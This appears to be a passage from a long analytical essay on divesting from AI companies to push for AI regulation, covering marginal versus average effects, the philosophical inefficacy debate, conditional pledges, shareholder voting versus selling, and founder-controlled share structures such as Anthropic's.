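Dividing a campaign's total effect by the number of investors or dollars in it gives the average effect. An investor who is deciding whether to sell needs the marginal effect, which is the difference their own sale would make, given what everyone else does.

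The average effect of a dollar equals the effect of one more dollar if every dollar adds the same amount. This is nearly true of the effect on companies' cost of capital while a campaign is small. In Berk and van Binsbergen's formula, that effect grows with γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the fraction of investors' wealth that divests. One more dollar adds about 2% more than the average dollar when γ is 2%, and twice as much when γ is 50%. So the shortcut of using the average works quite well for the financial effect of a small campaign, but that effect is tiny, at 0.44 basis points in their main estimate. The shortcut works badly for legislation, which is the more promising route.

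The expected marginal effect of a dollar divested can also equal the average effect when investors don't know how large a campaign will become. Some dollars in a campaign have no effect and others have a large one, so an investor who is equally likely to be supplying any of them can expect the average.

### A worked example

Suppose a legislature will regulate AI once investors have divested a certain amount, the threshold. F(x) is the probability that the threshold is x billion dollars or less, and therefore the probability of regulation once investors have divested x billion. If one fund divests another d billion, it changes this probability by

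F(x + d) − F(x) ≈ f(x) × d

Here f(x) is the slope of F at x, called the density. It is high where the threshold is likely to be.

The numbers in this example are invented. The best guess for the threshold is $500 billion, and the uncertainty around it follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of $100 billion. This means there is about a two in three chance that the threshold lies between $400 billion and $600 billion. A fund sells $1 billion of AI shares.

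| Amount others have divested | Added probability of regulation (standard deviation $100 billion) | Added probability of regulation (standard deviation $300 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.000000015 | 0.0003 |
| $50 billion | 0.00000016 | 0.0004 |
| $250 billion | 0.0002 | 0.0009 |
| $450 billion | 0.0035 | 0.0013 |
| $800 billion | 0.00004 | 0.0008 |

With the smaller standard deviation, a sale made when others have divested $50 billion raises the chance that the law passes by about one in six million. The same sale at $450 billion raises it by about one in 280, more than 20,000 times as much. At $800 billion the law has very probably passed already, so another sale adds little.

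If the standard deviation is $300 billion and the best guess stays the same, the figure at $50 billion rises to about 0.0004, more than 2,500 times what it was, while the figure at $450 billion falls from 0.0035 to 0.0013. Greater uncertainty spreads the estimated effect more evenly over the campaign's dollars, which raises it for early sales and lowers it for sales near the best guess. For a campaign that eventually reaches $1 trillion, the average effect is about 0.001 per $1 billion in both cases.

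Suppose regulation would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, saving an expected 80 million lives. At $50 billion, the fund's sale would save about 13 lives with the narrow curve and about 35,000 with the wide one. Two people who agree about the danger of AI, the value of the law and the most likely threshold could still differ this much because one is less sure about the threshold.

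The estimate also depends on the shape of the curve. A logistic curve looks like a normal one but has thicker tails. With the same average and a standard deviation of $100 billion, it gives about 0.000005 at $50 billion, about 30 times the figure from the normal curve. Nobody has data that would show which curve is right.

The example favors divestment by assuming that some amount of selling would move Congress. If there is a 90% chance that no amount would, all the figures in the table fall by 90%. Even $500 billion would be hard to reach, because the 25 largest American public pension systems would have to sell most of their AI investments.

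The example also ignores laws that pass for other reasons. The wide curve oddly gives a 5% chance that the threshold is below zero, which would mean that legislators act without any divestment.

### What philosophers say about buying a chicken

Philosophers have debated for decades whether someone in the position of the fund at $50 billion has a reason to act. Their usual example is a shopper deciding whether to buy a factory-farmed chicken. The supermarket won't notice one purchase, but if everyone stopped buying them, the farms would close.

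Peter Singer argued in 1980 that one more vegetarian will probably change nothing, but might be the one who brings demand below the level that keeps a farm open. A one in 10,000 chance of sparing 100,000 birds is worth as much as the certainty of sparing ten. In a similar example from 2004, Alastair Norcross supposed that the industry responds only when 10,000 people give up chicken, each of whom used to eat 25 a year. Each person then has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing 250,000 birds a year from being bred. That averages 25 birds a year, the number the person would have eaten.

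Kagan explains the mechanism with a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens for every 25 sold. If 67 people buy a chicken today, the butcher orders two crates, the same as for 66. If exactly 75 people buy one, the butcher orders three crates, and any one customer could have prevented the third by not buying. A customer who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens, so the expected effect is one chicken, whatever the crate size.

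Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that people often know enough to be almost sure they are far from a trigger. In Budolfson's example, Richard sells between 14,000 and 16,000 paper T-shirts a month and always prints 20,000, because they cost almost nothing to make. If sales passed 18,000, Richard would print 25,000 the next month. One purchase would cause one extra shirt on average only if it had a one in 5,000 chance of being the 18,001st that month. A customer who knows the sales history can see that the chance is far smaller.

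Budolfson thinks real supply chains work in much the same way. They contain buffers, such as unsold meat that goes to dog-food makers, which absorb a small change in demand before it reaches the farm. Nefsky similarly suggests that a farm may produce as many chickens as it has room for, and that if one butcher orders fewer, the distributor may look for another client. Something similar happens when an investor sells a share and a neutral investor buys it.

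In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden accepts that buffers exist but denies that they settle the matter. Buffers move the thresholds further apart without removing them, and a change that is harder to trigger is usually larger. Richard's customer can rule out triggering a change only because Budolfson's example gives the sales figures and the printing rule. Ordinary shoppers don't have the equivalent information about chickens, and Hedden argues that even industry experts couldn't work out where the thresholds are.

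*Counting Your Chickens*, by Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), puts numbers on this reply. They start from an economic estimate that a million extra purchases lead farms to raise about 760,000 extra chickens, or 0.76 per purchase. The effect is less than one because higher demand raises the price, which deters some other buyers. They then suppose that a shopper's uncertainty about the year's total follows a bell curve centred on 9.6 billion chickens, with a standard deviation of 10 million. The chance that the total falls in any particular range of one million is then at most about 4%. They calculate that a single purchase adds at least 0.68 chickens in expectation, even if production responds to demand in large, irregular jumps. The jumps average out because the shopper doesn't know which side of a jump the total will fall on.

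*Counting Your Chickens* says this reasoning fails when people can predict the total very precisely compared with the change needed to affect production. In that situation, which is the one Richard's customer is in, the effect of one purchase may be far below the average.

*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that if a buffer is so large that a whole group of consumers couldn't expect to break through it, the group has no more reason to act than the individual does. Similarly, the sale by the fund at $50 billion isn't uniquely futile if the entire campaign is likely to stop at $60 billion, because the campaign would also fail to break through the buffer.

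### Is selling a share like buying a chicken?

The argument about chickens begins with an average effect that economists can measure by observing what farms do when demand changes. No one has measured the average effect of divestment, because the record of earlier campaigns is too limited to show how much a billion dollars of divestment has changed any law. An investor could accept everything Isaacs and colleagues say about marginal effects and still find that the average is close to zero.

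Investors also know more about their position than shoppers do. Almost nobody has yet divested over the dangers of advanced AI, so the campaign is near the bottom of the curve. Hedden accepts a similar difference between voting and buying chicken, because voters know from polls roughly how close a race is. If one candidate is far ahead, a single vote has very little chance of deciding the result. The first fund to sell AI shares is a bit like a voter in a safe seat, but unlike the voter, who knows how many votes it takes to win, the fund doesn't know how much divestment it takes to change a law.

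The higher figures in the table result from that ignorance. Hedden observes that as people learn more about thresholds and what others will do, the expected effect of their own act will probably fall, except in the rare case where they turn out to be right at a threshold. Research on AI divestment would therefore be more likely to lower a figure like 0.0004 than to raise it. It can still be reasonable to act on such a figure, but campaigners shouldn't offer it as evidence that divestment works.

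The threshold may also move. Hedden concedes that the reply to Budolfson would fail if someone deliberately kept demand away from the trigger, but thinks this unlikely in farming, where many producers act independently. The AI industry has fewer and richer companies. If they lobbied harder whenever divestment grew, legislators would need more pressure to act, and the chance of crossing the threshold would be lower than the formula suggests.

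Another common objection, that there are too many steps between a sale and a law, applies to a whole campaign as much as to one sale. It is a good reason to doubt divestment in general, but no special reason for a small fund to leave it to larger ones. Isaacs and colleagues imagine shops that send their orders by carrier pigeon and wholesalers that pass them on by skywriting, with one in ten messages getting through at each step. Only 1% of the signals reach the farm, whether they come from one purchase or a million. Similarly, if a sale has a one in ten chance of harming the industry's reputation, and that harm has a one in ten chance of reaching a legislator, the chance that a sale affects a legislator this way is 1%, however many investors sell.

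#### Causing a law or only hastening it

In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky discusses another of Budolfson's arguments. If one car journey takes emissions past a harmful level, other drivers would have done so a fraction of a second later anyway, so the journey changes only the timing. Nefsky replies that emissions may one day peak and start to fall. If they peaked exactly at a harmful level, which is very unlikely, each journey would have made a difference.

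Suppose investors sell $100 billion of AI shares a year until they pass the threshold. A fund that sells $1 billion then brings the law forward by less than four days. Its sale determines whether the law passes at all only if the campaign would otherwise have peaked just short of the threshold. So x in the formula should be the most that others will ever have divested, not the total on the day the fund sells.

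#### What this means for small savers

Nefsky also thinks that expected-utility reasoning faces a dilemma. Ms. Lavish drives a large SUV for fun most Sundays. Ms. Green occasionally drives her old car to the woods to hike. If one of Lavish's trips produces the same emissions as one of Green's, the two trips have the same expected harm, so expected-utility reasoning implies that either both are wrong or neither is.

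Whether a small saver should sell also depends on the estimate. Suppose a teacher has $10,000 of retirement savings in an index fund, including about $4,000 of AI-linked shares. If a $1 billion sale saves 35,000 lives, selling that $4,000 saves 0.14 of a life, and the teacher would have a strong duty to sell. If the $1 billion sale saves 13 lives, selling the $4,000 saves 0.00005 of a life, and a slightly higher management fee might be reason enough not to sell. The effect per dollar is the same for teachers and billionaires, although most people would probably prefer to expect a lot of billionaires and little of teachers.

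### Early sellers and the people they persuade

Selling early doesn't make a sale's direct effect smaller. Kagan makes the equivalent point about the butcher's customers. Their place in the queue doesn't matter because only the day's total decides how many crates the butcher orders. If a campaign ends at a total of $450 billion, the first fund to sell contributed as much to that total as the last.

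The first fund doesn't know where the campaign will end, however. Suppose there is a 90% chance that others stop at $50 billion and a 10% chance that they reach $450 billion. With the narrower curve, the expected effect of a $1 billion sale is

0.9 × 0.00000016 + 0.1 × 0.0035 ≈ 0.00035

Almost all of this comes from the unlikely case in which the campaign takes off.

Suppose the fund's announcement persuades others to sell, and raises the chance of reaching $450 billion from 10% to 11%. The probability of regulation is practically zero at $50 billion and about 31% at $450 billion, so this adds about 0.0031, nearly nine times the direct effect of the sale. An early seller therefore matters mainly because it persuades others. A fund that raised the chance of reaching $450 billion by two percentage points would increase the probability of regulation more than one that sold ten times as much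 without announcing it.

To have much effect, the fund has to make a cascade of sales more likely, because persuading a few others isn't enough if the campaign stays small. If the fund's sale led others to sell $4 billion more but the total remained near $50 billion, the combined effect would still be less than one in a million.

Private sales are unlikely to send much of a political signal. Nefsky doubts that people send one by taking the subway or giving up a holiday, and quotes the philosopher Garrett Cullity, who thinks that joining a lobbying movement can send a signal but turning off the lights can't. Quietly moving a pension out of AI shares is like turning off the lights. A foundation that sells its AI shares after a public debate and sends its reasons to 50 similar foundations is more likely to be noticed.

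A fund's decision may also be evidence about what other funds will do, even if it doesn't influence them, because trustees with similar beliefs, advisers and legal duties will often reach the same conclusion. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* (2024) notes that nearly everyone in the debate has counted only the effects that depend on the person's own act, as causal decision theory requires. Evidential decision theory instead evaluates an act by what a person should expect to happen, given that they do it. On that theory, trustees who vote to sell could take some credit for the votes of 20 similar boards that also sell. Causal decision theorists would give them none, because the other boards would have voted the same way whatever these trustees did.

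Christiano (2019), in *Analyzing divestment*, gives a different argument for selling early, or at least for selling a little: the first dollar of divestment is very effective for its cost. An investor who has carefully balanced risk and return loses almost nothing by holding slightly less of one company, but the cost rises more steeply as the holding shrinks. This point about costs is sound, but a benefit can be large relative to its cost and still be negligible. The argument also concerns divestment's effect on a company's activities rather than on the law, and legislators would not notice a fund selling 1% of its Nvidia shares.

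### Conditional pledges

Funds that are waiting for each other to sell could each promise to do so once enough others have made the same promise. American states that join the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, for example, promise to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once states with a majority of electors have joined.

Suppose 20 funds each hold $20 billion of AI shares, and others have already divested $50 billion. With the narrower curve from the worked example, a fund that sells alone raises the probability of regulation by about 0.000005. If all 20 sell, total divestment reaches $450 billion and the probability rises to about 31%. Under a pledge that takes effect only when all 20 have signed, a fund's signature is decisive if the other 19 sign. Even if the chance of that is only 10%, signing raises the expected probability of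 regulation by about 0.031, some 6,000 times as much as selling alone.

A pledge also means that no board has to sell first, and it shows campaigners how close they are to the threshold. If the pledge takes effect at $400 billion and investors with $300 billion have publicly signed, campaigners can see that they need another $100 billion. They would learn much less from letters in which boards say they are "monitoring the situation".

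These advantages depend on the condition for the pledge to take effect. If every fund must sign, a single board can block the others. A more practical pledge sets a total amount and lets any group of funds meet it, but then each signature is less likely to be decisive. If the amount is too high, the pledge may never take effect, and funds that would have sold alone have a reason to wait. By 2022, the voting compact had been open for 15 years without reaching the majority it required.

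Trustees who expect the condition not to be met could sign for good publicity. A binding contract would prevent that, but trustees who must act in their members' interest may be unable to commit their successors to a sale years in advance. The sale would also be hard to coordinate, because if everyone knows that $400 billion of shares will come onto the market on one day, each fund will want to sell the day before.

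Investors can also set conditions for companies, for example by promising to buy again once a developer accepts outside audits. *Socially Responsible Divestment* analyses this with a model of an investor who cares about both returns and social harm but can't commit to future trades. Refusing to invest deprives harmful companies of capital but gives them no reason to reform. Conditional investment rewards reform, though it also helps the company grow. In the model, companies reform only if the investor's concern is moderate. An investor who cares too strongly will stay away even after a company improves, and the company, expecting this, doesn't reform. People who think AI could kill everyone would have the same problem, because a developer would be right to doubt that they would buy again in return for an audit.

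### When a sale makes regulation less likely

In the worked example, more divestment never lowers the chance of a law. But real campaigns can provoke opposition, as the fossil fuel campaign did in Texas, and an early seller's effect is so small that even very little opposition could outweigh it.

The fund that sells $1 billion when others have divested $50 billion adds 0.00000016 to the probability of regulation. Suppose its sale also has a one in a million chance of causing a political backlash, which would make an AI law 20 percentage points less likely to pass by other routes. That risk lowers the probability of regulation by 0.0000002, so on balance the sale makes regulation slightly less likely. Nobody could measure such a small chance of a backlash, so nobody could say whether the sale helps or harms.

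A campaign can be worthwhile as a whole even if its first members do harm. The first $20 billion of sales might alarm the industry's allies but be far too little to impress anyone else, while $400 billion might overwhelm those allies. The marginal effect of selling would then be negative at first and positive later. This is another argument for conditional pledges, because opponents have less to attack before anyone sells, although a public pledge could alarm them too.

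A campaign can also move harm elsewhere. Carpendale warns that a divestment campaign to help animals could be directly harmful if people replaced meat from large animals with meat from a larger number of small ones. Similarly, a campaign against the AI developer with the best-known safety promises might help a less careful competitor.

### What a usable estimate would need

An investor who wanted to estimate the effect of a particular sale would need at least the following:

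1. A specific law, and an estimate of how much it would reduce the danger. An accident-reporting rule and a cap on training runs have different values and different thresholds.
2. The difference the investor makes compared with what would have happened anyway, which Halstead, in *Is impact investing impactful?*, calls additionality. If the fund was about to sell because of high prices, the financial effect of selling is not additional, though a public moral statement might be.
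3. The type of money and the company's need for it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz advises against investing in any AI company that could plausibly be short of funding, in a passage that appears in *Which stocks or ETFs should you invest in to take advantage*.
4. A range for how much others will eventually divest, with a probability for each part of the range.
5. A similar range for the threshold, including the chance that there isn't one and the chance that it moves as the industry responds.
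6. The number of other investors the sale will persuade, and how much it changes the odds that the campaign takes off.
7. The probability and size of a backlash.
8. The cost of selling, and what the same money and effort could achieve in another way. Nye and colleagues argue that people should choose between collective efforts in proportion to their expected benefits. They favour lobbying, union organising and work in close elections over merely performative acts.

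A fund could fill in the second and third items from its own records and the company's accounts, and it could estimate its costs. It would have to guess the threshold and the backlash. It should then repeat the calculation with several guesses and publish the full range of answers rather than the midpoint. If the range runs from slightly harmful to 35,000 lives saved, the midpoint mostly reflects how optimistic the highest guess was.

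## Would investors do more by keeping their shares?

An investor who sells a company's shares can no longer vote on what the company does. Three economists who compared selling with voting concluded that voting usually works better, as long as most shareholders care at least a little about other people. Voting is less likely to work at AI companies, because founders control several of them and most outside shareholders have opposed even mild proposals on AI. Votes also change companies rather than laws, which seriously limits their use to people who want regulation.

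### How voting compares with selling

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, built a model in which each company's production pollutes. The pollution does total harm worth h, and the company can avoid it by paying d for a cleaner process. If h is greater than d, society gains from the clean-up.

Each investor gives some weight, λ (lambda), to other people's gains and losses. An investor with a λ of 0 is purely selfish, and one with a λ of 0.01 would give up $1 if it brought others more than $100.

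Suppose shareholders vote on the clean-up. An investor who owns a fraction s of the company loses s × d if it goes ahead. The other shareholders lose the rest of d, and the world gains h. The investor therefore votes yes if

λ × [h − (1 − s) × d] > s × d

For a shareholder with a tiny stake, the right-hand side is close to zero, so they vote yes whenever h is greater than d, as long as their λ is above zero. The clean-up therefore goes ahead if most shareholders care even slightly, and those who voted against it must also pay their part.

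Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with DuPont, which in 1984 could have burned a toxic chemical, PFOA, for $19 million. It released the chemical into the Ohio River instead, causing about $350 million in damage. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont, so burning the chemical would have cost them $3.8 million, and they would have voted for it only if their λ was above about 0.01. An investor with $500,000 spread across the whole American stock market would have lost 19 cents. The vote is hypothetical, since there is no evidence that the Bronfmans took part in the decision.

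Selling works through the share price, much as in Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner's model. Some companies clean up to win investors back, but neutral investors limit the fall in price. If a fraction μ (mu) of investors divest, the fraction of companies that clean up is

μ − k × μ × (1 − μ)

Here k is the cost of the clean-up divided by the extra profit investors expect for bearing a company's risk. When neutral investors need little reward for risk, they buy readily and k is large. If the formula gives a negative number, no company cleans up. The values of k in this table are invented.

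| Investors who divest (μ) | Companies that clean up if k = 0.5 | Companies that clean up if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5% | 0% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 0% |
| 80% | 72% | 48% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Investors also have to be willing to lose money by divesting, because in the model clean companies earn less but their shares cost the same. An investor will refuse if λ × h is less than three-quarters of d, even when everyone else has divested. If that is true of the most concerned investor, nobody divests. A campaign therefore needs at least one investor who cares enough to bear most of the cost of a clean-up alone.

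All companies would clean up only if all investors divested, so even the least concerned investor would have to care enough to divest. If all companies faced DuPont's choice, every investor would need a λ of about 0.04 or more. With voting, all companies would clean up if just a majority of investors had a λ above zero.

Selling works better than voting when most investors are selfish. The selfish majority votes down every clean-up, but a concerned minority can still lower share prices by selling. Even then, some companies keep polluting. Selling can also do harm by pushing companies into clean-ups that cost more than the damage they prevent.

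In some versions of the model, either all the concerned investors divest or none do, because each finds divesting more worthwhile when others have already done it. Persuading one very large investor, such as Norway's national fund, could then lead all the rest to divest. Such a campaign would grow suddenly, as the riot does in Granovetter's model.

### Does the model fit AI?

Investors who think AI could kill everyone put h extremely high, so λ × h is greater than d even if they care only slightly about other people. The main difficulty is that Broccardo and colleagues assume everyone agrees on h, while shareholders in AI companies disagree widely about it. A shareholder who cares about others but thinks AI is safe will vote against restricting it, so campaigners need a majority who both care about others and believe AI is dangerous.

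In the model, a company can also clean up and keep selling the same product. This fits an AI developer that agrees to outside audits fairly well. But shareholders who want a developer to stop building more powerful AI systems are asking it to give up the growth they paid for, and a competitor may build those systems instead.

Ordinary investors would also lose more than 19 cents if restrictions covered the whole industry. Someone with $10,000 in an S&P 500 fund would lose about $2,000 if a restriction halved the value of AI-linked companies. In the model this doesn't change the vote, because the benefit to the world grows along with the loss. But this holds only if a dollar matters just as much to people after they have lost a lot of money, and a pensioner might well vote no because each remaining dollar would matter more.

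Broccardo and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their analysis is that it leaves out politics. They think selling is better than voting at changing what people want. The news media cover a shareholder vote at most twice, when the company announces it and when it counts the votes, but they can report on a divestment campaign every time somebody famous joins. For people who want a law, this exception may matter more than the main result.

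### How shareholders have voted on AI

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta receive most of the AI proposals that American shareholders vote on. Average support for these proposals fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote.

Founders' votes hide some of the support from other shareholders at Alphabet and Meta. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) and *Meta AGM Results* estimate the results without those votes. The Alphabet estimate excludes all shares that carry ten votes each, and the Meta estimate excludes Mark Zuckerberg's shares. Both assume that the excluded shares voted as the board recommended. The table also includes the 2025 results from Microsoft (2025), where no founder holds a majority.

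| Company | Proposal | Support | Estimate without founders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on oversight of data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
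| Meta, 2026 | Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Amazon, 2026 | Report on data centres and emissions targets | 18.4% | Not estimated |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on oversight of data used for AI | 13.4% | Not needed |

None of these proposals would have passed even without the founders' votes. But by the same estimates, 96% of the other votes at Alphabet and 85% at Meta supported giving every share one vote. Outside shareholders apparently want the power to overrule the founders, though they don't yet want to use it to restrict AI.

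The proposals are also much milder than what people who fear advanced AI want. No proposal in the table would have a company slow down or stop training larger models. Only 13% of the votes at Microsoft favoured a report about data, so a proposal to cap training would presumably get less support.

It has also become harder to get a proposal to a vote. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, used to review companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot, but they largely stopped for the 2026 season. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), shareholders submitted about 789 proposals that year, down from 951, and about 7% of those voted on won a majority. Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, and four went to a vote anyway. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot.

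The next test will be four proposals that SOC Investment Group filed for 2027, asking Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle whether their AI spending is paying off. SOC lists all four under 30 November 2026, so there are no results yet. They might do better than earlier AI proposals, because an investor with no interest in safety may still want to know what a company earns from spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. (SOC's 2026 proposal at Alphabet, about immigration policy, got 1.8% of the vote.) The answers could also affect regulation. If AI turned out to earn very little, legislators would have less to lose by limiting it, but good figures would give the companies a new argument against limits.

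A proposal can influence a company without passing. Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025, then cited it as a reason to vote against the 2026 proposal on AI oversight. It may have had other reasons for creating the committee. The evidence on pollution is better. Broccardo and colleagues cite a study of individual plants which found that companies cut toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions after environmental investors targeted them with proposals.

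### Founders who can't lose a vote

In *Exit vs. Voice*, a summary of their research, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales give Meta as an example of a company where engagement can't work. Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes at Meta's 2026 meeting, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had about 53% at Alphabet's. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Shareholder AI activism*, investors such as the Church of England have tried to push technology companies towards more responsible AI policies but have failed because of the companies' unusual governance.

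Anthropic's arrangements leave outside shareholders with even less influence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the classes of stock:

- Class A is the kind the public can buy. Each share has one vote, but all of them together can never have more than 49.9%.
- Class F is a single share that belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It has 50.1% of the votes on almost everything, and no claim on profits.
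- Class T is also a single share. It belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees use it to elect a majority of the board.
- Class N has no votes except where the law requires them. Its holders are mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google.

Anthropic told investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. The exception is when most of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, in which case its votes follow the split among Class A holders. An outside campaign could therefore matter if it divided the founders, but it would first have to persuade some of them.

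Founder control can also protect safety, because shareholders who want faster growth are as unable to overrule Anthropic's founders as those who want more caution. The trust is supposed to help the company pursue the public good as well as profit, but *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described it as still "a kind of modest experiment". At the time, a large enough majority of stockholders could act as a check on the trustees.

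An investor who sells Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta shares therefore gives up very little power. The argument for keeping shares to vote is stronger at Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, where outside shareholders could win a vote if enough of them agreed. Even there, most shareholder proposals are only requests, so the board can ignore them if they pass.

### Holding shares on conditions

A fund could also keep its shares and promise to sell them if the company doesn't meet certain conditions. For example, it might give a developer two years to admit outside auditors and start reporting serious accidents. The fund would keep its votes in the meantime, and managers would know what they had to do to keep it as a shareholder.

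The model in *Socially Responsible Divestment*, by the economists Alex Edmans, Doron Levit and Jan Schneemeier, suggests that this works only if the company believes it can keep the investor by meeting the condition. If a fund demands that a developer stop building advanced AI, it is in effect selling its shares two years later.

A fund's threat to sell its shares puts little financial pressure on a developer, because neutral investors would buy most of them. The threat might do more through publicity. When a fund sells because a developer refused outside audits, the sale draws attention to a specific failure that legislators could correct with a law. Legislators learn much less from the sale if the fund never asked the developer for anything.

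The fund also has to keep its word. If the shares have doubled by the deadline, its trustees will be tempted to accept a vague promise from the company and keep them. Broccardo and colleagues point out that investors who divest face a similar temptation, because once their announcement has changed some companies, they can make more money by quietly buying shares in those that haven't changed. They suggest that investors such as Norway's national fund are more believable because these investors regularly disclose all their holdings.

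Some investors tried to set conditions before Anthropic's public offering. SOC Investment Group asked the company to delay the offering, as *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO* reported, and in October wrote to three of the banks selling the shares. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, urged Anthropic to pause until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*.

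Anthropic went ahead with the offering in November. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion after costs from the offering and a private sale held at the same time. Google bought about $10 billion of the shares, and the chip company Broadcom bought about $1 billion. With suppliers this willing to invest, Anthropic could easily do without a cautious pension fund's money.

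### Keeping AI shares to pay for safety work

Some people who fear AI own AI shares because they expect the shares to rise most if AI advances quickly, which is also when safety work would be most urgent. They could then sell the shares and use the money to hire researchers, lobby for a law or buy computing power for safety experiments.

Suppose a foundation has $100 million and thinks AI is equally likely to advance quickly or to stall. A diversified portfolio would be worth $120 million in either case. AI shares would be worth $200 million if AI advanced quickly and $40 million if it stalled, which also averages $120 million. If a dollar of safety spending does three times as much good when AI advances quickly, the AI shares would fund a third more good on average than the diversified portfolio.

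The result depends on when money is most useful. If a dollar does three times as much good when AI stalls, perhaps because researchers then have time to finish their work, the AI shares pay for a third less. The foundation may also struggle to spend a sudden gain well, because it can hire only so many experienced safety researchers. The money also comes too late if the shares soar only a few months before a catastrophe.

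A fall in AI shares could come at a particularly bad time for a group that holds them while campaigning for regulation. If investors started to expect a strict law, the shares would fall, and the group would have less to spend just as the bill came up for a vote.

A great deal of charitable money already depends on the price of AI shares. Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and Lichtenberg reports that the company put 846.8 million shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. Those shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Not all of this will go to safety work, but any that does will grow when Anthropic does well and shrink in a crash. A small foundation could do more by holding something different, because if it also holds AI shares, its money adds little in good times and runs short when other funders' money does.

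The foundation should at least avoid buying new shares from a developer that needs the money.

### Can shareholders judge AI fairly?

Even honest shareholders can talk themselves out of supporting a pause. They may read reassuring articles more closely than worrying ones and put off supporting a cap until the evidence is stronger.

Nobody seems to have measured this among people who own AI shares. The investment experiments in England and Israel suggest that the worry is reasonable, but also that selling might not restore people's old opinions.

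The conflict of interest matters most for people who influence policy, such as legislators with AI shares, leaders of safety charities and pension trustees. According to Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, some of the biggest American public pension plans stood to gain from Anthropic's offering. A trustee whose fund has just made a large profit on Anthropic may be slow to support a law that would reduce that profit.

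Diversification reduces the temptation. Suppose a policy researcher has $200,000 in savings and expects a cap on training runs to halve the price of AI shares.

| Part of savings in AI shares | Loss if the cap passes |
|---|---|
| 50% | $50,000 |
| 40%, as in an S&P 500 fund | $40,000 |
| 5% | $5,000 |

The researcher can get close to the lowest figure without picking individual shares. An equal-weighted S&P 500 fund puts about 0.2% into each company, so Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together make up about 1% of it. A fund that leaves out technology companies may work less well, because some index providers put Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in other sectors. Betting against AI shares would remove the interest in their success, but would give the researcher a reason to hope for a crash.

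*Poll on De/Accelerating AI* reports the results of an informal LessWrong poll of about 30 people, with the caveat that they may not be typical. LessWrong is an online forum whose members often discuss the dangers of AI. Voters agreed relatively strongly that it is okay to pay for AI but not to invest in it. They also strongly supported a pause in AI development if it applied worldwide.

This rule allows subscriptions, which give developers money, but forbids holding existing shares, whose trading does not. For those shares, it is therefore a poor way to keep money from developers. It makes more sense as a way to avoid a conflict of interest, because a subscriber can cancel at any time and has no reason to hope that the developer's profits will grow.
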